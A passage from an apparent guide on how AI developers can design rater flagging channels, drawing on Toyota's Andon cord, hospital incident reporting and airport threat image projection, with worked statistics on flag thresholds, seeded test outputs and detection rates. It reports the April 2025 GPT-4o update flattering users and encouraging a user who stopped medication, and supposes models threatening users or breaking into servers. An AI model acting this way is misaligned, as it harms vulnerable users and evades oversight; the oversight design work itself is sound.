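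A single flag shouldn't start that countdown. Raters in the earlier invented example sent about 1,000 false flags a week, and checking a chatbot's remark takes longer than checking a seat belt. The developer could instead start the countdown when raters flag at least five outputs in a group of 50 from the same run. If they mistakenly flag 0.5% of harmless outputs, the chance of this happening with a sound model is

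$$P(X \ge 5) = \sum_{k=5}^{50} \binom{50}{k}\,0.005^k\,0.995^{50-k} \approx 0.0000055$$

At 200,000 outputs a week, or 4,000 groups of 50, this rule would cause a false alarm about once every 45 weeks if mistaken flags are independent. If every output were obscene and raters flagged only 30% of them, the first group would almost certainly start the countdown. The rule should also require flags from several raters, so that one person who flags everything can't trigger it.

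Such a system depends on someone answering. Liker and Meier advise companies not to install cords until they have team leaders ready to respond. Lean Blog describes a hospital that sent its "stop the line" calls to an email inbox or a phone line that sometimes went to voicemail.

Having the cord doesn't mean people will pull it, either. Schifferes (2007) reported in *The triumph of lean production* that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord 2,000 times a week, while workers at a new Ford truck plant in Michigan pulled it twice. He attributed Ford's figure to generations of mistrust between workers and managers. Liker later told Lean Blog that Ford had also created team leaders to answer the calls. But Ford's finance department then warned the plant that it might eliminate the role if team leaders didn't prove their value.

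Raters who think a flag might halt an expensive training run could wait to raise one until they are certain. The instructions should therefore explain that a flag is a request for someone to review the behavior and doesn't stop anything by itself.

### Virginia Mason's alerts

Virginia Mason, a medical center in Seattle, introduced its own version of the Andon cord in 2002 after its executives visited Toyota. Staff have to report anything that could harm a patient and halt any activity that could make the harm worse. Some people worried that mistakes were too common for this to work. "The fear was that we would never get the line started again," recalls Cathie Furman, then the senior vice president for quality, in Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade*.

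At first, the hospital accepted only "significant" events as Patient Safety Alerts. Staff and executives often disagreed about what was significant, and their long arguments delayed repairs. In February 2005, the hospital began accepting every safety concern and sorting the alerts by severity. *Alert system helps stop error before it harms* (2009) gives time limits of 24 hours for resolving red alerts, 72 hours for orange and a week for yellow. For a red alert, a senior executive goes to the scene and decides whether to remove the people involved from work.

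About 1% of alerts were red and 8% orange. By the end of 2014, staff were sending an average of 879 alerts, apparently per month, according to Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases*. If the earlier shares still held, about nine alerts a month would have been red, 70 orange and 800 yellow. The hospital could therefore accept every concern without halting its work. A developer can do the same by logging every flag and reserving disruptive steps for a few.

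Virginia Mason also made serious alerts hard to dismiss. In the early years, an executive who thought an event didn't qualify needed Furman's agreement, and she took doubtful cases to the chief executive. Since 2007, an executive has needed a board committee's approval to close a red alert. A developer could likewise require a second person's approval before anyone closes a serious flag.

It is less clear how much safer the alerts made patients. Virginia Mason Institute reports that liability claims fell by 74% between May 2005 and May 2015, but gives no comparison with similar hospitals. Virginia Mason had also started apologizing to injured patients quickly and paying their additional costs. That could have reduced claims even if the number of injuries stayed the same.

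Serious problems also remained. Associated Press' *Virginia Mason denied full accreditation after inspection* (2016) reports that inspectors found the hospital out of compliance in 29 areas. Becker's Hospital Review's *Virginia Mason regains full Joint Commission accreditation* reports that the hospital regained full accreditation months later and said most of the issues concerned its dialysis unit.

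The alert system can't help when people keep their doubts to themselves. In November 2004, a technician preparing for a procedure filled a syringe labeled as contrast dye with a clear antiseptic, and the patient, Mary McClinton, died 19 days later. The two liquids looked identical and had stood in similar bowls. Some staff had already seen this arrangement and wondered whether it was safe, but as one doctor put it, "the wondering hadn't gone any further".

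### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT, even though some of its testers had voiced doubts about the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback and ChatGPT's memory. One change rewarded the model for responses like those users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal. That signal had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

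Before a release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations and had internal experts talk with the model at length, which it informally called "vibe checks". It also ran A/B tests, which compared a small number of users' reactions to the new version with reactions to the old one. The evaluations generally looked good, and the A/B test users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

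OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its researchers were studying related problems. Its safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. Tests for other misbehavior, such as deception, mainly tracked progress. The company therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few subjective remarks, and it chose to launch.

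The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version of ChatGPT reinforced users' doubts and anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking the truth "so clearly and powerfully".

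By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours, and it later described the launch as "the wrong call".

The testers were experienced model designers who knew how OpenAI wanted the model to behave and had time to explore it. A rater employed through a vendor usually has neither advantage. A company that can overrule its own experts because of favorable metrics can ignore a rater even more easily, unless it has decided in advance how it will respond to a flag.

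OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release. It also committed to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good, but didn't specify how strong those signals have to be. In July 2025, Georgetown Law wrote that outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had made the changes it promised, because the company had published only general summaries and had not arranged independent verification.

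The public may also never learn that a launch was blocked. OpenAI could show that it was keeping the promise by publishing a list of the releases its testers had questioned, with their concerns, the test results and what the company decided.

### When an impression justifies a delay

An obvious objection to OpenAI's promise is that someone will find almost any new model slightly off. If each of 20 testers independently has a 10% chance of saying so about a sound update, the chance that at least one does is

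$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

A company that blocked every release that drew a single vague remark would block nearly nine out of ten sound updates. But a remark can justify a short delay for testing even if it doesn't justify an indefinite block. The developer then has to compare the consequences of waiting with those of releasing a faulty model.

A tour guide at the Takaoka plant said that Toyota's leaders might have to choose between losing $1 million now by stopping the line and losing $10 million later by letting it run. If stopping were certain to prevent the larger loss, it would be worth doing whenever the chance of that loss was above 10%.

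A model release needs a slightly longer calculation, because a test may miss the fault. Suppose a sound update gives each user one unit of benefit a day, and a faulty one does ten units of harm a day for four days before the developer withdraws it. A two-day delay costs each user two units if the update is sound. If the update is faulty, testing has a 50% chance of revealing this and preventing 40 units of harm, so the delay saves 20 units on average. With *p* as the probability that the update is faulty, waiting is better when

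$$20p > 2(1-p), \qquad p > \frac{1}{11} \approx 9\%$$

The number of users, about 500 million a week for ChatGPT at the time, doesn't affect this threshold because it multiplies both sides equally. The severity of the harm matters much more. If a faulty update did 100 units of harm a day, a 1% chance of a fault would justify the delay. A developer might still set the threshold too high, because it bears much of the loss from a delay while its users suffer much of the harm from a fault.

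The number of worried testers can show whether an update has crossed the threshold. Suppose one update in 50 is faulty, and each of the 20 testers has a 25% chance of finding a faulty update slightly off, compared with 10% for a sound one. Hearing from at least one tester barely raises the probability of a fault, from 2% to 2.3%. Hearing from at least four raises it to

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.775}{0.02 \times 0.775 + 0.98 \times 0.133} \approx 11\%$$

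where 0.775 and 0.133 are the chances that at least four testers object to a faulty update and a sound one. A developer that waited only in these cases would delay about one update in seven, for two days each. Most of those updates would turn out to be sound, but the faults it caught would still make the delays worthwhile. As with raters' flags, the testers would have to record their impressions before discussing them.

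OpenAI hasn't said how many testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update, or how often they had similar doubts about earlier ones. Without those figures, it's impossible to tell whether the testers' doubts should have been enough to delay the update. A developer can avoid this uncertainty by recording testers' impressions of every release, including the ones that go well.

A delay also achieves little if nobody knows what to test. If testing had only a 10% chance of finding the fault, the delay would be worthwhile only if the probability of a fault were above one in three. Testers should therefore save the conversation that bothered them. From a remark such as "It told me to quit my job tomorrow", the developer can design a test that could take less than a day, giving the old and new versions the same rash plans and counting how often each version encourages them.

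If nobody can explain what feels wrong, the developer can first release the model to a small group of volunteers. OpenAI planned to do this for some updates. The developer would have to read the volunteers' comments as well as count their ratings, because people may give a thumbs-up to a model that flatters them.

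## Reporting back to raters and testing the channel

A rater may never learn that their flag led to a test or delayed a release. A developer can report back with a receipt confirming that the flag arrived, a verdict on whether reviewers confirmed it, or a periodic summary of what flags have changed. Software can send receipts with almost no staff time. Explaining a verdict on every flag could take as long as reviewing the flags, while a monthly summary for a whole project might take an afternoon.

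A developer that promises a personal answer to every flag may break that promise if it receives too many. In *Acting between guidelines and reality*, an interview study, Swedish health-care managers wanted to write back to every employee who reported an incident, but they received so many reports that they left the minor ones unattended.

### Studies of feedback in medicine

Health workers often complain that they report problems and hear nothing. In *Policy implementers’ perspectives of the implementation of the national guidelines*, a nurse at a South African public hospital said that the lack of feedback "really puts you down". But little evidence shows which replies lead people to report more.

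Benn, Koutantji and Wallace (2009), in *Feedback from incident reporting*, reviewed 23 health-care reporting systems and interviewed 19 safety experts from fields such as aviation, rail and shipping. More than 90% of the systems sent newsletters or similar publications to all staff, but only 39% told the person who filed a report what happened as a result. The experts believed that quick replies and visible repairs encouraged further reports. They based this on long experience, but nobody had properly compared the different kinds of feedback. *Interventions to increase clinical incident reporting in health care*, a review of attempts to raise reporting by any method, found only four studies that met its standards.

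Evans, Smith and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluation of an intervention aimed at improving voluntary incident reporting in hospitals*, compared ten South Australian hospital units that received an intervention with ten that did not. The intervention included training, a one-page form, a telephone line, newsletters and individual replies about serious incidents. Over 40 weeks, reports from inpatient areas that received it rose by about 60 more per 10,000 patient days than reports from the control units. Reporting also improved in emergency departments, but not in intensive care units.

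Individual replies can't explain much of this, because only about 12% of reports received one. Doctors in the three units that held at least three feedback sessions filed more reports than doctors in the other seven units combined, but they may have been keener to begin with. The phishing study's result on positive feedback has a similar weakness.

*Increasing Patient Safety Event Reporting Among Pediatric Residents* credits individual feedback with the largest increase in reports at a California children's hospital. Trainees filed an average of 8.8 reports a month before their supervisors began telling them what had come of each report, and 12.3 afterwards. But the average had risen more after earlier lectures on reporting, from 0.6 to 5.8. The study had no comparison group, and the differences between the steps were not statistically significant.

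Randomized trials in western Sweden give clearer evidence, although they are small. *Impact of information letters on the reporting rate of adverse drug reactions* (Johansson, Hägg and Wallerstedt, 2011) tested one-page letters sent to 77 of 151 clinics three times in 2008. Each letter described a recent case and explained which side effects to report. The 77 clinics sent 79 reports and the others sent 52, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, the 77 clinics sent 37 reports of the kinds that Swedish rules require, such as serious or unexpected reactions, and the others sent 15. This difference only just reached statistical significance, and fewer than a third of the people who answered a survey at the 77 clinics said they had received a letter.

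Johansson and colleagues thought that detailed replies to individual doctors might do more to increase reporting. A trial in the same region in 2006 gives this some support, though it included only 115 doctors. Doctors who reported a side effect received either the usual reply or the usual reply with extra information about the drug. Of those who received the fuller reply, 39% reported more than once during the study, compared with 22% of the others.

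If these results carry over to raters, individual replies would encourage them to keep flagging, while summaries would help them flag the right things. But even a good reply may have less effect on raters than on doctors, because doctors can use information about a drug with their next patient, while a rater may never see the corrected model.

More contact with investigators does not always produce more reports. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of a program in which nurses at a Los Angeles hospital chose a medication problem, reported examples of it and later heard about its causes and the planned remedies. In an early test on two units, reports rose from four to ten a week. In a longer test on another unit, nurses filed 41 reports in six months, down from 48 in the previous six. Seferian and colleagues suspected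 that the nurses had told investigators about problems in person instead. Interviews revealed 20 of the 21 causes the investigators identified, and 17 of those 20 appeared in no report.

A safety team could likewise learn more from a short conversation with a rater than from the original note. Asking a question also shows the rater that someone has read the flag. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives* reports that surveyed health workers generally welcomed follow-up questions for this reason, and 42% said that feedback on their reports would further encourage reporting. Unlike a verdict, a question doesn't have to reveal what the safety team thinks of the behavior.

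### How a verdict can change ordinary scores

A developer that tells raters what it thinks can change the scores it uses to find out how people judge its model. A hospital has little reason to worry about teaching doctors too much, because a doctor who learns to recognize a dangerous side effect becomes better at the job.

Suppose a rater flags the pancake recipe in which the chatbot asks the user not to close the window, and receives the reply, "Good catch. We don't want the model to act as if it has feelings." The rater might then start marking down every chatbot that says it enjoyed a conversation, even though the rubric doesn't mention this. If 100 of 1,000 raters receive similar replies and each changes one choice in ten, 1% of all choices change.

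These changes all favor colder chatbots, so they don't cancel out the way random disagreements among raters partly do. A reward model could learn this preference from the scores, even though the changes seem trivial beside the raters' ordinary disagreement. The developer might then mistake its own opinion for the raters'.

Rejecting a flag can also do harm. A rater who hears "this is normal for the model" may stop flagging the behavior, even if a later checkpoint does it far more often. No published study appears to have measured either effect in AI rating. The Swedish trial suggests that feedback can change what people report, but it did not examine whether the letters changed anything else about their work.

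Telling raters the verdicts on their flags does help, because those who learn that a wrong date is not a concern will send fewer mistaken flags. The developer can send an explanation immediately if it would be willing to add the same explanation to everyone's instructions. For example, it could explain that researchers had told a model to play a manipulative salesman.

Other verdicts should wait until raters have finished scoring that model. On a project that lasts months, the developer could instead send everyone a summary on the same day and compare scores before and after. It would learn more by sending the summary to a randomly chosen half of the raters first, then having both halves score the same ordinary responses. If the two groups' scores differ by more than chance would explain, the summary has influenced the ratings.

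### A sample reply and summary

Since raters may hear nothing more until the end of a project, the receipt has to do some of the work of a personal reply. The receipt for flag F-20831 could read:

> Thank you. We saved your flag F-20831 at 10:16 UTC for the client's safety team. The team starts with the flags that look most urgent. It may not read every flag, but it keeps them all and searches them when a similar problem appears. Everyone who sends a flag gets this message, so it does not mean you were right or wrong. Please keep scoring by the rubric as before, and flag the same behavior again if you see it. You can add details under this number. We may ask you about what you saw, and we will pay for the time you spend answering. When scoring ends, we will tell everyone on the project what we learned from the flags.

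The receipt does not promise a personal review of every flag, because that promise, though warmer, would be false in a busy week. It also gives no deadline, because a four-hour limit would reveal that the system had classed the flag as urgent.

The summary can be more specific because the raters have finished scoring:

> Raters on this project sent 96 flags, which led us to test the model for five kinds of behavior and correct two of them before release. We found one of the two because a single rater reported that the model claimed to have changed a user's settings. We had planted some of the flagged outputs to test this channel, and raters were right to flag them.

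### Measuring the detection rate

Searching a random sample of unflagged outputs would be an inefficient way for a developer to learn what raters overlook. If raters miss 14 alarming outputs among 200,000, a sample of 1,000 has about a 7% chance of containing any of them.

Airports face a similar problem, because the officers who inspect X-ray images of baggage rarely see a real bomb. Many airports use threat image projection, which adds prerecorded X-ray images of bombs, guns or knives to the images of some ordinary bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that airports use these images to improve detection and to identify officers who miss too many threats. Many countries require the system.

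A developer can adapt this by placing seeded items, which are outputs already known to be alarming, among raters' ordinary tasks. The best source is an earlier checkpoint of the same model, since its outputs will resemble the others in style. The system assigns the seeds to raters at random and keeps their scores out of the training data and evaluation results. No rater should receive more than one or two, because showing 60 seeds to six people would mostly measure those six people's habits. Seeds should also be rare, since people find targets more easily when they see them often.

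The developer should tell raters in advance that it plants some outputs and that missing one won't affect their pay. Airports judge individual officers by their test results, but a rater's response to one planted output reveals very little about the rater. If raters detect 30% of planted outputs and each rater receives one, seven in ten will miss it, including many careful people.

Suppose the developer plants 60 seeds over four weeks and raters flag 18 of them. The estimated detection rate is 18/60, or 30%. With so few seeds, the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, is

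$$\frac{\hat d + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat d(1-\hat d)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where *d̂* is the measured rate, *n* is the number of seeds and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 18 flags from 60 seeds, the interval runs from about 20% to 43%. If the developer repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the true rate. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many seeds.

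Now suppose that reviewers confirm six flags on real outputs in one week. If raters flag 30% of alarming outputs and reviewers confirm all the correct flags, the estimated number of alarming outputs is

$$\frac{6}{0.3} = 20$$

The two ends of the interval give estimates of about 14 and 30. Chance adds further uncertainty, because even if the detection rate were exactly 30%, six correct flags would be plausible with as few as 9 alarming outputs or as many as 39. The estimate of 20 is therefore rough, but the six confirmed problems are probably not the only ones.

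Flags on seeds should go through the same filter and reviewers as other flags, because those steps can miss real problems. If raters flag 18 of 60 seeds but reviewers confirm only 12, the channel detects 20% of the seeds. Six confirmed flags on real outputs would then suggest 30 alarming outputs, not the 20 implied by the raters' 30% flag rate. Reviewers shouldn't know which outputs are seeds, but the system should reveal the seeds to them before anyone pauses a training run or delays a release. It should also leave seeds out of the flag counts for each checkpoint.

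### What a week without flags means

The detection rate also shows how much a developer can conclude from silence. If a model produces *k* alarming outputs in a week and raters detect each one independently with probability *d*, the chance that they flag none of them is

$$P(\text{no flags}) = (1-d)^k$$

At a detection rate of 30%, the results for 20 alarming outputs and for two are

$$0.7^{20} \approx 0.0008, \qquad 0.7^2 = 0.49$$

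The chance that raters flag none of a week's alarming outputs is less than 1 in 1,000 if there are 20 of them, but about 1 in 2 if there are only two. A week without flags is therefore strong evidence against 20 alarming outputs but very weak evidence against two, and two may be enough to matter if one comes from an agent that has broken into a server.

By the usual 5% standard, one silent week rules out nine or more alarming outputs. If the true detection rate is 20%, at the low end of the interval, it rules out only 14 or more. A longer silence is more informative. If the model produces two alarming outputs every week, the chance of four silent weeks in a row is only about 6%. But the developer can combine weeks this way only if the model and working conditions stay much the same, and during training each week may bring a different checkpoint.

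A week without flags could also mean that the button has stopped working. Seeds help tell these cases apart. The 60 seeds, spread evenly over four weeks, come to 15 a week, and the chance that raters flag none of them in a given week is 0.7¹⁵, or about 1 in 200. If no flags arrive, the developer should check the channel before drawing any conclusion about the model. If raters flag four or five seeds and nothing else, the developer can put more trust in the absence of flags on real outputs.

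### Where seeds can mislead

A developer can plant only behavior it already knows about. It can partly address this limit by including seeds whose behavior isn't listed in the raters' instructions. Suppose 30 of the 60 seeds show listed behavior, such as threatening the user, and the other 30 show unlisted behavior. If raters flag 16 of the first group and 2 of the second, the overall rate is still 30%, but the rate is 53% for listed behavior and 7% for unlisted behavior.

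The lower rate is probably a better guide to how raters would respond to something new. If all 20 alarming outputs in a week showed unlisted behavior, raters would flag none of them about one week in four. At the average rate, that would happen less than once in 1,000 weeks. Six confirmed flags on unlisted behavior would suggest about 90 alarming outputs. Two flags out of 30 are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap should make the developer wary of relying on the average. Easily overlooked behavior needs its own estimate for the same reason. If most seeds are lurid threats, the measured rate will overstate how often raters would flag a calm remark about switching off security alerts.

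Raters may also learn to recognize seeds. Airport threat images have this problem because, as Riz à Porta and colleagues note, some look unrealistic due to visual flaws or implausible scenarios. A seeded chatbot response might refer to an older event or use a phrase that the current model never uses. Raters who spot such signs could flag seeds at a high rate while missing real problems.

Seeds can also make raters less likely to flag real outputs. If the developer plants 15 seeds in a week when the model produces five alarming outputs, three quarters of the alarming outputs raters see are planted. Some raters may decide that anything shocking must be a test. This is a particular problem when a model writes that someone is grading its answers, because the rater might think the developer wrote the remark. The developer should instruct raters to flag suspected seeds like any other output, and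 should pay the same for those flags.

The developer can test whether its seeds are recognizable by showing people outside the project an equal mix of seeds and real alarming outputs. If they identify the seeds much more than half the time, raters probably can too. The developer should also retire seeds after a few uses and compare how often raters flag old seeds and similar new ones. If raters flag 50% of the old seeds and 25% of the new ones, they may have been discussing the old ones with each other.

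When two raters judge every output, the developer can check the detection rate without seeds. Suppose one group of raters correctly flags six outputs, the other group also flags six, and two outputs are on both lists. The second group found two of the first group's six, or one third, so the estimated total is

$$\frac{6 \times 6}{2} = 18$$

Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. It works for behavior nobody foresaw, but it assumes the two groups detect outputs independently. If both groups notice the obvious cases and overlook the subtle ones, the estimate will be too low. With only two outputs on both lists, the estimate is also very uncertain.

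### Measures for an auditor

An auditor should bring some seeds the developer has never seen, because a developer could train raters to recognize its own. The auditor also needs the records of reviews and later decisions, since a high detection rate achieves little if nobody acts on the flags. The patterns below are reasons to investigate further, though some could have other causes.

| Measure | Pattern | Likely failure |
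|---|---|---|
| Detection rate for listed and unlisted behavior | Raters flag many seeds with listed behavior but few others | Raters treat the examples as a complete list |
| Detection rate at each vendor | Raters at one vendor flag far fewer seeds than raters doing the same tasks elsewhere | Fear, time pressure or poor training at that vendor |
| Arrival and opening times of test flags | Some never arrive, or urgent ones filed on Friday remain unopened until Monday | Faulty routing or missing deputies |
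| Share of correctly flagged seeds that reviewers confirm | Raters flag the seeds, but the filter ranks them low or reviewers reject them | Poor triage |
| Share of confirmed flags followed by a test, a correction or a written decision | Confirmed flags accumulate with no further entries | Nobody with authority acts on them |
| Share of raters who flag another seed after their first flag | Raters who received no reply flag fewer later seeds than raters who did | Missing feedback |
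| Scores for a fixed set of ordinary responses | Scores change after a summary, but only among raters who received it | Feedback is influencing ordinary ratings |
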